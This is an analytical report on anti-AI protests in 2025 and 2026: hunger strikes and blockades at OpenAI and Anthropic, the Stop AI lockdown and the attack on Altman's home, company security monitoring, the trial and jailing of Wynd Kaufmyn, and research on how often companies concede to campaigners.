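Trazzi replied from London that most of this applied to Reichstadter, not to him. He was asking Hassabis to say one thing. He considered this reasonable given Hassabis's earlier statements about safety, and thought Google DeepMind might well agree. He also denied casting Hassabis as a villain.

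Samin agreed that his comment was mostly about Reichstadter, but he had a different objection to the London demand. He thought the other major companies would almost certainly never all agree to stop unless the US government made them, so Hassabis's promise would never take effect and would only show where he stood. Samin suggested that the strikers instead ask Google DeepMind to call on the government to stop every company, perhaps on condition that China did the same.

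Another participant in the discussion thought that Samin had just described the demand's main advantage. If the promise required no sacrifice from Google DeepMind, the company could easily make it, and the campaign would gain a good deal of publicity.

The disagreement is about how much a promise is worth before its condition is met. Samin is right that one executive's promise would not slow anything down. But Trazzi described it to Waite as a first step towards coordinating a halt, ideally under an international agreement, and a public position has some value for that. If the heads of all the leading companies had publicly made the same promise, a government proposing a treaty could have quoted them, and they would have found it harder to lobby against the treaty. Samin's alternative would have pushed in the same direction more directly, but it would have required more of Hassabis, who would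 have had to campaign for a halt.

Neither company granted anything in September 2025, which fits Samin's prediction. His explanation, that the demands were too big, fits less well. If size were the reason, the smaller demands should have done better, but Anthropic didn't publicly offer Reichstadter even a conversation.

A different argument in the same discussion explains that more easily. One participant had told Trazzi in person, before the fast, that the game theory didn't work. Google DeepMind should ignore him, he said, whether he was unwilling to die or actually did die. Granting a hunger striker even a small request would give the next protester a reason to starve. On this view, both companies would have stayed silent whatever the strikers asked for. But they would also have stayed silent if they had barely noticed the strikes.

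A participant pointed out that if just one chief executive answered the strikers, the others would look callous for staying silent, so the campaign needed only one answer. None of them answered publicly while Trazzi was fasting.

Trazzi also wanted to get other people to act, and he had some success. Sheremet joined him within two days. In San Francisco, Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, told The San Francisco Standard that she might begin her own fast. Critics on the forum argued that if the recruits weren't willing to die either, the threat was no stronger, and if they were, Trazzi had drawn them into more danger than he would accept himself.

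The two men also disagreed about publicity. Samin doubted that a hunger strike would get much coverage in the United States, but said he would partly change his mind if a story went viral there with a good message. Trazzi answered that Business Insider had already published two pieces and that he had given three interviews in 24 hours. The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News also covered the protest, which was a lot of attention for three men. It is unclear whether the message was good, because the condition in Trazzi's demand was easily lost when other people summarised it.

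They agreed to look back at the end of the year, and another participant scheduled an email to remind them both on December 20. Trazzi later offered his documentary as the best answer he could give.

### Back at the doors in 2026

Reichstadter returned to Anthropic in March 2026 with the Stop the AI Race march, Futurism reported. Saturday marches like this one were a poor way to meet employees. In his cheerful account of the July march, Sloan describes a marching band and a route past a baseball stadium during a game, but he mentions no conversation with anyone from the companies. The hunger strikers had sat outside through the working week, when the same employees had to pass them every morning and evening.

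More than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on November 19, 2026, the day its shares began trading. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, saw at least four of them, including Reichstadter, in handcuffs for blocking the front doors. Police then formed a wall around the entrance. People also protested in New York, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).

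Reichstadter had barricaded OpenAI's doors before he fasted outside Anthropic, and on the ninth day of the fast he was already telling Wilkins that people should go and lock the companies' doors shut. This order of events doesn't support the conclusion that Anthropic's silence in 2025 drove him from asking for a meeting to barring the door.

Katsuyama reported that AI researchers were among the protesters that day. The term is too broad to establish that former Anthropic employees took part, since many AI researchers work at universities and nonprofits, and Trazzi himself is still called one.

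### When the critic was a colleague

Anthropic's leaders had meanwhile responded publicly to criticism from a former employee. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from the company. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused them of gambling with people's lives. Huamani (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, noted that others inside and outside the industry had already raised similar concerns.

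The reaction to Coxon's posts was nothing like the one Reichstadter got. In *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal technology blog, paddo (2026) recounts that colleagues called them "broadly accurate" and that the company's alignment lead, who works on making models behave as intended, put the chance of extinction this decade at more than 10%. Amodei replied within five days, saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

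Coxon's central accusation was close to the one Reichstadter had made a year earlier, that the company was knowingly putting everyone's lives at risk. The accusation therefore can't explain why Amodei answered Coxon and not Reichstadter. But Coxon had worked at the company, and he had given up equity to speak. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before it would have vested, and he pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation.

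Coxon also had a large audience. His announcement had more than 115 million views the day after he posted it and 169 million by September 13, which paddo calculates was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI attracted. With so many people watching and Anthropic's own staff publicly agreeing with Coxon, silence would have been awkward for the company, as it never was with a man protesting on the pavement. Because Coxon had both credentials and an audience, it is unclear which of them moved Amodei to reply.

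These are also the clearest statements of concern from people at Anthropic, because they spoke openly instead of leaving a protester to report what they said. The statements support Trazzi's belief that many Anthropic employees took the danger seriously. They are weaker support for the idea that a protester outside could turn that concern into a change of course, since Amodei agreed with most of what Coxon said and then, as paddo puts it, published a plan to keep building.

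Google DeepMind offers a similar case. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes how a former employee sent a proposal directly to Hassabis, who forwarded it to senior policy staff. They left it unattended until Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that managers had insisted the company would not sign. The writer thinks the effort may have made the Pentagon more hesitant, but resigned after the deal. Unlike Trazzi, whose letter a colleague was said to have passed on, the writer worked at the company, had a specific proposal and had evidence that the chief executive had received it.

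## What internal messages show about lockdowns and security

The hunger strikers could only guess what Anthropic and Google DeepMind were telling staff about them. OpenAI's side of a November 2025 lockdown is easier to follow because WIRED obtained Slack messages that employees received during it. Most other accounts of that day retell WIRED's story, so they don't independently confirm it.

### The lockdown of November 21, 2025

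The episode began on the Sunday before the lockdown, when Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's two founders, argued with other organisers about the wording of messages for a demonstration. Matthew Hall, whom members had elected leader less than three weeks earlier, said that Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening and punched him several times in the head when he refused. According to Futurism, Hall said Kirchner was apologetic the next morning but also told him that the "nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Members phoned the police, but the call had no result.

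Stop AI expelled Kirchner and at first dealt with the matter privately. Then he missed a court hearing over an earlier blockade at OpenAI, and members found his apartment unlocked and nobody there, though his laptop and phone were still inside. They called the police again and warned AI companies that they didn't know where he was.

Early on Friday, Kirchner announced on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Hoodline's *Alleged Threat Sends OpenAI's Mission Bay HQ Into Lockdown* (2025) reports that the emergency call came at around 11 a.m. According to Goldman, callers told the police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people".

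OpenAI warned its employees on Slack. Wilkins's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* quotes an employee's message that someone from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had been on site before. The company told people to stay inside while its security staff worked with the police. Employees leaving the building were told to take off their badges and avoid clothes with the OpenAI logo, according to KnowTechie's *OpenAI locks down after alleged protester threat*. Staff later received an update that there was "no indication of active threat", according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*.

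Stop AI's public statement doesn't quite match what the callers told the police. The group was worried that Kirchner might be a danger to himself or others, but wrote that it was "unaware of any specific threat". The difference is puzzling because the callers were fellow activists. Perhaps one of them had heard something the others hadn't, or a fear came across as a threat in the call to the dispatcher, but OpenAI had no time to find out.

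The police circulated an internal alert describing Kirchner as armed and dangerous. Stop AI members told The Atlantic that they didn't consider him a danger to the public and were more worried about his health. He was still missing in April 2026, and there is no known attack by him on anyone at OpenAI.

### What the groups meant by nonviolence

Stop AI, which had earlier chained people to OpenAI's doors, called itself "deeply committed to nonviolence" and said it had notified security at the major American companies working on superintelligence.

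PauseAI disavowed Kirchner by name. Its protest rules are much stricter than Stop AI's. It counts property damage as violence and forbids volunteers to chain themselves to doors, barricade gates or trespass. Maxime Fournes, its chief executive, described a typical protest as people standing in one place and perhaps giving a speech, without stopping anyone from getting to work.

Stop AI regards blocking a door as nonviolent. It has drawn on *The Methods of Nonviolent Action*, a 1973 book by the political scientist Gene Sharp, whose list of methods includes sit-ins, "nonviolent obstruction" and deliberately seeking imprisonment. Both Stop AI and PauseAI promise that nobody will get hurt, but only PauseAI also promises that employees will be able to get in and out of the building, which matters to a company's security staff.

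Neither promise covers someone who has left. Kirchner had publicly committed to nonviolence many times, and friends said they had believed him. After Stop AI expelled him, it could warn people about him but could not control what he did.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on Friday, April 10, 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It started a fire at an outside gate but hurt nobody. About an hour later, police responded to a report that a man was threatening to burn down a building at OpenAI's headquarters. They recognised and arrested him, according to the local news site Mission Local. Goldman reports that he had also tried to smash the building's glass doors with a chair.

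The suspect was Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20. Authorities said he had travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman and had written about the danger AI posed to humanity (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Officers also found a manifesto that advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors (Ellis, Elinson and Li, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, 2026).

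OpenAI had not commented on many earlier pickets and marches, but it issued a statement that morning confirming the attack and the threats at its headquarters. Altman published a longer response on his blog the same day, with a photograph of his husband and son. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes his hope that the photograph might dissuade the next attacker.

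Altman linked the attack to a New Yorker investigation published a few days earlier, in which most of the people interviewed described him as manipulative and hungry for power. He called the article "incendiary" and wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". An editor at the newsletter Transformer pointed out that this blamed critical journalism for the firebomb. Altman then said on X that he regretted some of his wording, The Spokesman-Review reported.

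Altman also asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" while the debate about AI went on. Mother Jones' *After the Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) took "tactics" to mean that he thought such reporting was dishonest and led to violence, which is a lot to infer from one word. He also wished for "fewer explosions in fewer homes", so he may have meant only firebombs, though a Stop AI member could reasonably have wondered whether he also meant blockades. Altman and OpenAI are not known to have blamed Stop AI or PauseAI.

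Other people did connect the groups with the attack, because Moreno-Gama had used both groups' online forums. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him over two years on its Discord server and found no explicit call to violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that midnight was near and it was "time to actually act". According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026), a moderator replied that PauseAI would ban anyone who called for violence. PauseAI later removed him from the server. Stop AI said he had introduced himself on its forum, asked "Will speaking about violence get me banned?", and stopped posting after being told firmly that it would.

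If these accounts are accurate, the moderators enforced their rules. Enforcing them could keep talk of violence off the forums, but no one could learn from it what he would do next. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, was unpersuaded. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young and anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence, and she counted the November lockdown among the warning signs. She may be right about some individuals, but executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, have issued the same warnings, so her argument can't apply only to protesters. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* made a similar point about Altman's appeal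 by asking who had escalated the rhetoric in the first place.

Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against grouping people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He advised engaging with critics of AI, because ignoring them breeds resentment and, at the margins, extreme behaviour. He cited the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. If Lubrano is right, a company that doesn't respond to peaceful protesters takes a small security risk. However, his example is two centuries old, and nothing suggests that Moreno-Gama had ever tried to get an answer from OpenAI.

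### Security since the attack

The threats didn't stop in April. Five days after the firebombing, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's top executives was "going to be killed" and he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. That month, according to Ellis and colleagues, another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened employees' children over something he believed had been stolen. Neither man is known to have belonged to a protest group.

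Mother Jones found that on April 11, the day after the attack, OpenAI was advertising four corporate security jobs, including a risk analyst and a head of security for San Francisco. Companies seldom draft and approve four job descriptions overnight, so OpenAI had probably decided to hire before the attack.

Security consultants had also anticipated a market. In March 2025, more than a year before the attack, one such firm, RANE Network, offered a federal energy regulator a report on "anti-technology sector sentiment". Boguslaw (2026) obtained the offer for *Private Intelligence Firms Selling Dossiers on AI Data Center Critics*. In a May 2026 webinar, RANE's analysts discussed artists, trade unions and laid-off workers who protest against AI, and warned that some anti-technology and environmental groups had turned to violent extremism. Boguslaw argues that the lawful July march in San Francisco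 fits the criteria that RANE and two other firms use to choose what to watch, but he doesn't show that any of them watched it or that an AI company bought their reports.

The evidence about Anthropic is more direct. In September 2026 Boguslaw reported that Anthropic had advertised for an intelligence specialist whose duties included tracking "terrorism, crime, activism" and hostile states. Anthropic had also told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". Its security staff were already watching several people whom it reported to the police. Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment.

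Some of this monitoring predates the attack on Altman. In a 2025 podcast, an Anthropic security manager said an alert about a rescheduled protest had helped the company keep a travelling executive away from it. Boguslaw treats this as an example of monitoring activists, but the manager didn't say what the protest was about, and a company might also steer an executive around a marathon.

Boguslaw also objects to Anthropic's decision in August to report a user who had told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Amodei as his target. That case involved a threat of violence rather than a protest, though the man later said he was joking. According to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), the company went to the police the following Tuesday, four days after the message, and the man had not been arrested or charged by early September.

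Later that month Anthropic told employees to work from home because its security guards might strike over pay, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*. The company evidently sends staff home for reasons other than violence, so telling them to stay away doesn't by itself show what managers thought of the protesters.

Nobody has documented any effect of these measures on lawful pickets, and protests continued. Hundreds of people marched to three companies' offices in July, Hunter reported, and in August protesters carried balloons into the lobby of OpenAI's Bellevue office, according to Bishop. Elliot Callender's hunger strike outside Anthropic reached its tenth day on December 2, according to Pho, less than two weeks after the arrests KQED reported at the same building. The measures could still have had subtler effects, such as guards moving people further from a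 door or employees growing warier of stopping to talk.

### Did security concerns make protest easier to dismiss?

The lockdown was a response to a specific threat. People who knew one man well had warned about him, and the police took the warning seriously. OpenAI is not known to have done anything similar for an ordinary protest. When dozens of people gathered at its headquarters over the Pentagon contract in March 2026, less than four months after the lockdown, some employees walked in and out past them and others watched from the gym.

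The Slack warning tied the threat to Stop AI, even though Kirchner had left the group by then and its members had raised the alarm about him. The employee who wrote the message probably named the group because colleagues would recognise it. But someone who read only that message would have associated Stop AI with the threat without knowing that its members had tried to prevent one. WIRED obtained only some of the messages, so another may have explained this.

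The advice about badges and logos could also have affected protesters. The hunger strikers' best access to a company had been through employees who stopped on the pavement, and employees told to hide where they work are less likely to stop. But passers-by in London were already staring at the ground in September 2025, two months before the lockdown, so the averted eyes at OpenAI in March 2026 are weak evidence that the advice had this effect.

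Anthropic's job advertisement is better evidence that a company treated protest in general as a security matter, because it lists activism alongside terrorism and crime. Yet Anthropic apparently let Guido Reichstadter sit outside its office for 30 days, and within weeks of the advertisement Amodei publicly agreed with much of what Jacob Coxon had said, so its security staff could watch activists without its leaders dismissing the activists' arguments.

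The companies were ignoring peaceful protesters even before the lockdown. OpenAI didn't answer KQED's question about the May 2024 picket, and neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind responded publicly to the hunger strikes. Violence hurt peaceful campaigners most clearly in their dealings with the press. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was flying to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress when a man attacked Altman's home. When she landed, reporters wanted to ask her about him.

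## What police and court records show

OpenAI told reporters almost nothing about the protesters who blocked its doors, but it asked the police to remove them. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors*, a press release from June 2026, summarises trial testimony that OpenAI called 911 during a Stop AI blockade on February 22, 2025. The release comes from the prosecutors who had just won the case, so it is less reliable than a transcript. But the basic facts were hardly in dispute. KQED reported before the trial that the three defendants readily admitted obstructing OpenAI's business and were fighting the charges to draw attention to their cause.

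### The blockades at OpenAI

Stop AI's blockades began in September 2024. According to the group's notice for a planned trial, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter faced charges for blocking the road in front of OpenAI's Third Street building on September 12 and the entrance to its Florida Street office on September 24 and October 21.

It is unclear who called the police on those days, what warning officers gave or how many people they arrested. OpenAI could have called, but it shared the Florida Street office, so another tenant or the landlord could have too. Police also don't need a company's request to clear a road. Some people in the group believed that the Florida Street gates opened straight onto the public pavement. If they were right, trespass would have been harder to prove there.

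In the February 2025 blockade, Reichstadter put a steel chain through the handles of the front door on Third Street and locked it. He then sat down in front of it with several others, including Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. After OpenAI called the police, officers told the group that they were on private property but could go on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

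KTVU reported three arrests for trespassing, while the District Attorney's press release mentions only citations. Both are probably right, because police in California usually release people arrested for minor offences with a citation, which is a written order to appear in court.

The blockade took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed. OpenAI asked for the protesters to be removed, and it was the police who offered to let them move to the pavement. The company could perhaps have waited for them to leave, since few if any employees needed the door. But a locked exit is dangerous if anyone is inside, and OpenAI couldn't know how long the group would stay.

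Police returned to OpenAI's headquarters on December 4, 2025, and arrested Reichstadter. A judge had ordered him to stay away from the premises after an earlier arrest, but on December 3 he announced on X that he would keep protesting there. It is unknown whether OpenAI called the police this time. The order gave the police a reason to act that they hadn't had in February. Instead of leaving with a citation, Reichstadter was still in the county jail the next day, held without bond.

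### The charges

The District Attorney's office charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours over the February blockade: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot.

OpenAI's call helped make the charge of interfering with a business possible. Under section 602.1 of California's Penal Code, obstructing a business becomes this offence only when someone refuses to leave after a request from the owner, or from an officer acting at the owner's request. Whether OpenAI wanted a prosecution is unknown. Prosecutors decide whether to bring a criminal case, and a company that has complained can't withdraw one.

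Nobody has described a riot outside OpenAI that afternoon, but the law behind the riot charge also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after police tell them to leave. A group sitting in front of a chained door could fit that description.

The cases moved slowly. Kirchner and Reichstadter were originally due in court on January 6, 2025, before the February blockade. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) describes a hearing on November 21, the day of the OpenAI lockdown, that ended with a postponement to December 5. Kirchner missed the hearing, and Judge Maria Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. The court then moved the December date to January 29.

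Kaufmyn eventually went on trial without Reichstadter or Kirchner. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* described her as the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. The outcome of the charges against the two men is not public.

### The subpoena for Sam Altman

In November 2025 an investigator from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer, walked onstage at a theatre where Sam Altman was speaking and tried to hand him a subpoena. The office described Altman as a potential witness in a criminal case and said it had already tried to serve him at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*.

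The Daily Beast's *Billionaire AI Overlord Ambushed Onstage* reported that a security official took the subpoena instead of Altman, while the audience jeered the investigator. In California, a subpoena can still count as served if the person refuses to take it, so the incident didn't settle whether Altman had to appear.

Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On November 21 Evangelista left the decision to the trial judge, and in December the court quashed the subpoena. Kaufmyn said as her trial opened that her lawyers hoped to issue it again, but there is no sign that they did or that Altman testified.

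Altman's testimony might have helped Kaufmyn by making a jury take the danger of AI more seriously, since he headed the company she blocked. She had quoted his remark that the worst outcome would be "lights out for all of us". But the remark was already public, an expert could describe the risk without him, and he had nothing obvious to add about what happened at the door in February.

It is unclear whether anyone else from OpenAI testified. Someone told the jury about the company's 911 call, but that could have been a police officer.

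### The necessity defence

The necessity defence excuses a crime that someone committed to prevent a greater harm. In California the defendant must prove that she acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, didn't create a greater danger than the one she was trying to prevent, and reasonably believed her act was necessary. If the evidence on any of these points is too weak, the judge can refuse to let the jury consider the defence.

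Stop AI had planned to use a necessity defense from the start. In its notice for the January 2025 trial, the group argued that the blockades were justified because OpenAI was building something that could kill everyone. Reichstadter also invoked a "right of necessity" just before he chained the door in February.

The facts of the February blockade made the argument difficult. Kaufmyn said she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. Even if she was right, that is a long time for an emergency, and she could have spent it lobbying, organising or protesting on the pavement a few feet away. The closed office was probably a bigger problem, because blocking a building when hardly anyone was due to work there could do little to delay a dangerous AI system.

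Stop AI's best answer was that the danger could arrive before it became obvious. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke at the group's press conference before the trial, compared the companies to people holding a gun to everyone's head. People threatened with a gun don't have to wait for the shot before they act. But the comparison works only if the blockade could have stopped the threat, and when the group described what the blockades had achieved, it talked about publicity. Reichstadter told KQED that they had "gotten attention around the world".

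We know only part of how the court handled the necessity defence. Before the trial, Kaufmyn was saying "if we get the necessity defense", and she expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed it and less if he didn't. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, then testified for her, so Judge Michael Begert probably let the jury hear at least some evidence about the danger. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), a Hebrew news report, says the jury was not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law. This implies that the jurors weighed the defence, but no account of the trial reports whether Begert told them they could acquit her on that ground.

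What the verdict means depends on whether the jurors received that instruction. Without it, they would have had to convict Kaufmyn even if they all thought AI might kill everyone. If they did receive it, they rejected at least one part of her argument, though not necessarily her claim that AI is dangerous.

### The verdict and the sentence

San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced on June 9, 2026, that the jury had found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. Jenkins said the verdict rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". She didn't say in the release who was in danger. Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans", given Russell's testimony. Both read a lot into a verdict that may have depended on little more than whether Kaufmyn refused to move.

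One of the four convictions, for business interference, did not stand. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* quotes Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, as saying that Begert dismissed the charge "because of first amendment issues". She may have been referring to the law's exemption for activity that the constitution protects. Of the four charges, this one depended most directly on OpenAI's request, but dismissing it left the trespass conviction in place.

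Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get about 30 days. Begert sentenced her to 14 days, of which she would serve seven because each day in jail counted as two. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees or work them off with 128 hours of community service. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order, which was stricter than the police had been in February 2025, when they were willing to let Kaufmyn protest a few feet from the door.

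Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, condemned Kaufmyn's imprisonment on behalf of a human rights group and urged the authorities not to punish activists disproportionately. The objection has some merit, because the protest was peaceful and the office was closed. But Kaufmyn went to jail for refusing to stop blocking a door, and Khan doesn't mention that the police had offered to let the protest continue on the pavement.

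### Was she the first person jailed?

Kaufmyn reported to jail on August 14, 2026, the day after her 69th birthday. Other outlets repeated the claim in Shugerman's (2026) headline, *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI*. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) said only that she was "believed to be" the first. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) also suggested that hers was the first conviction of any kind over anti-AI activity.

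Kaufmyn was not the first AI protester to be jailed. Reichstadter was in San Francisco County Jail in December 2025, eight months before her, after his arrest at an OpenAI protest. But he was awaiting trial, while Kaufmyn was serving a sentence. She may well be the first person to serve a jail sentence for protesting against AI, and no earlier case has come to light. However, nobody appears to have searched court records in other cities and countries, so "first in the world", which ynet put in quotation marks in its headline, remains unproven.

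### The arrests at Anthropic

The blockade of Anthropic's headquarters on November 19, 2026, the day its shares began trading, grew out of a rally of more than 100 people. KQED reported that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September, was at the rally. Many of the protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

At around noon, dozens of people sat or stood in the doorway. Private security guards failed to persuade them to leave, and police made arrests at about 2:30 p.m., according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). This sequence suggests that the guards or their employer called the police, but no report confirms it. The guards may have worked for the building's owner rather than Anthropic.

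Most of the people in the doorway evidently avoided arrest. Pho reported that after police handcuffed Reichstadter and three others and lined up across the entrance, Stop AI members kept holding signs and walking around the building. Police lieutenant Mark Moreno told Pho that the four would each get a ticket and a court date and then be released. The department itself confirmed only that there had been arrests, and would not give the number or the charges while it was investigating.

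Reichstadter faced lighter consequences that day than in December 2025, even though he was blocking a door this time. This was probably because the stay-away order covered OpenAI's premises but not Anthropic's.

Anthropic has made no known comment on the blockade or the arrests. KQED quoted a statement on the company's website that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Draws San Francisco Protest Over Human Control of AI* (2026) added that Anthropic says it hasn't built a system capable of this. Neither outlet presented these general statements of the company's views as a reply to the protesters.

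If any of the four go to trial, they may try the necessity defence again, this time citing Anthropic's prospectus. A defence lawyer could try to show a jury the prospectus's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which Pho quoted, and wouldn't need to subpoena Amodei to do so. The warning would support the claim that the danger is real, but it wouldn't show that sitting in a doorway could prevent it.

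Police in New York made at least four more arrests that day at the Nasdaq building in Times Square. *Protestors against Anthropic IPO arrested after rally in Times Square* (Pak, 2026) lists a different set of groups, including the Sunrise Movement and New York Communities for Change. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that one of their main worries was that workers' pension funds would lose money if AI shares collapsed. Because these arrests took place at the stock exchange's building, they aren't evidence of how Anthropic treats protesters at its offices.

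### What the companies chose, and what others chose for them

OpenAI's known role in the case of the jailed protester was limited to the 911 call and the dispute over Altman's subpoena. The police first offered to let the protesters move to the pavement, prosecutors chose to take a sit-in at a closed office to a jury trial, and a judge set the sentence. OpenAI may have privately encouraged the prosecution or been indifferent to it.

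The same caution applies to the arrests at the student sit-in in Washington in August 2026, because OpenAI was one of the building's occupants and Wilkins's report doesn't establish who wanted the students removed.

The court proceedings also showed that OpenAI had called the police on Stop AI protesters and that Altman's lawyers were asking a judge to excuse him from testifying. OpenAI had not commented to reporters, which made it look as though the company and Altman were ignoring the group.

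### What the protesters got from the trial

Stop AI said the trial would be the first at which ordinary jurors were asked about the threat of extinction from AI. Some in the group thought an acquittal would leave them legally free to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances, but it wouldn't have, because one jury's decision doesn't bind the next court.

The group got an eminent scientist to testify, but few people outside the courtroom were paying attention. About 20 members attended the press conference on the first morning of the trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice, since she had learned the date only the previous Thursday.

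Kaufmyn's jail term attracted far more coverage than the hearing. Within five days of her surrender, outlets in Britain, Israel and the Arab world had run the story, and IBTimes UK quoted her as saying that she was willing to go to prison to "sound the alarm". She had expected something like this, and had said before the trial that she would accept the consequences and was focused on getting the message out.

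The blockade led to seven days in jail, which began nearly 18 months later, and to fines or community service. Reichstadter spent time in jail without having been convicted. None of this got OpenAI to say whether its work was safe, and the one attempt to compel an answer, the subpoena, failed before the trial began.

The penalties don't seem to have deterred the group. Kaufmyn promised to keep organising from jail, and Reichstadter was blocking Anthropic's door three months after her jail term began. But Kaufmyn also said that Stop AI had begun to shift its focus from company executives to San Francisco's legislators, even before her sentence barred her from OpenAI's offices. "They're the ones that need to stop those companies," she said outside City Hall. She had particular hopes for Rafael Mandelman, an acquaintance who was president of the city's Board of Supervisors.

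## How a change can be traced to protest

It is hard to establish whether a protest changed a company's policy, because the people who made the decision seldom explain it. Research on protests against other companies gives a rough idea of how often companies give in and what makes them more likely to, but explaining why one company changed one policy takes evidence about that particular decision.

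### Protests and share prices

Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, and a co-author measured how investors reacted to 342 protests against publicly traded American companies between 1962 and 1990. They found the protests in New York Times coverage.

Share prices move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with protest. King and his co-author therefore used 239 days of earlier prices to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market. They then calculated the abnormal return, which is the gap between what the shares did on a given day and what that relationship predicted:

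abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the shares usually follow the market, and α is their expected return on a day when the market doesn't move. The researchers added up the abnormal returns from 20 days before each protest to five days after, starting early because organisers often announce a protest in advance.

Over those 26 days, share prices ended up an average of 1.03% lower than expected. When the researchers excluded protests that coincided with other company news, such as an earnings announcement or a lawsuit, the average shortfall shrank to 0.40%. That is still statistically distinguishable from zero, but other news probably explained a good part of the 1.03% shortfall.

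The subject of a protest mattered more than its size. Protests about workers' interests were associated with a further fall of about 4 percentage points, and protests about consumers' interests with one of about 5.5. Each extra paragraph of coverage in the Times was associated with a further fall of 0.1 points. The number of protesters, the number of organisations behind them and an accompanying boycott made no detectable difference. Companies that the Times had covered heavily over the previous year lost less, perhaps because investors already knew their faults.

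A falling share price gives executives a reason to listen, but the researchers didn't record whether any of these companies gave in.

### How often companies concede

Boycotts provide better evidence on concessions. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. According to Scholars Strategy Network's *Brayden King*, a profile that summarises his publications, 25% of the companies conceded. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, and attention had a stronger effect on companies whose reputations had recently declined.

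This 25% is a base rate, meaning how often companies in general concede after campaigners target them. It is probably too high, because the sample leaves out boycotts that no newspaper covered, and those are unlikely to have achieved much. The Stanford Social Innovation Review (2003) argued that people mostly remember the boycotts that worked, and that a full count would probably show that most fail.

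Many of the concessions also required little change to a company's main business. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) gives the example of a 2001 boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota logo on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to increase its spending with minority-owned businesses by 35%. The spending promise was costly, but neither concession required Toyota to make fewer cars.

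The base rate also includes companies that would have made the same change without a boycott, so the chance that a boycott makes a difference could be much lower.

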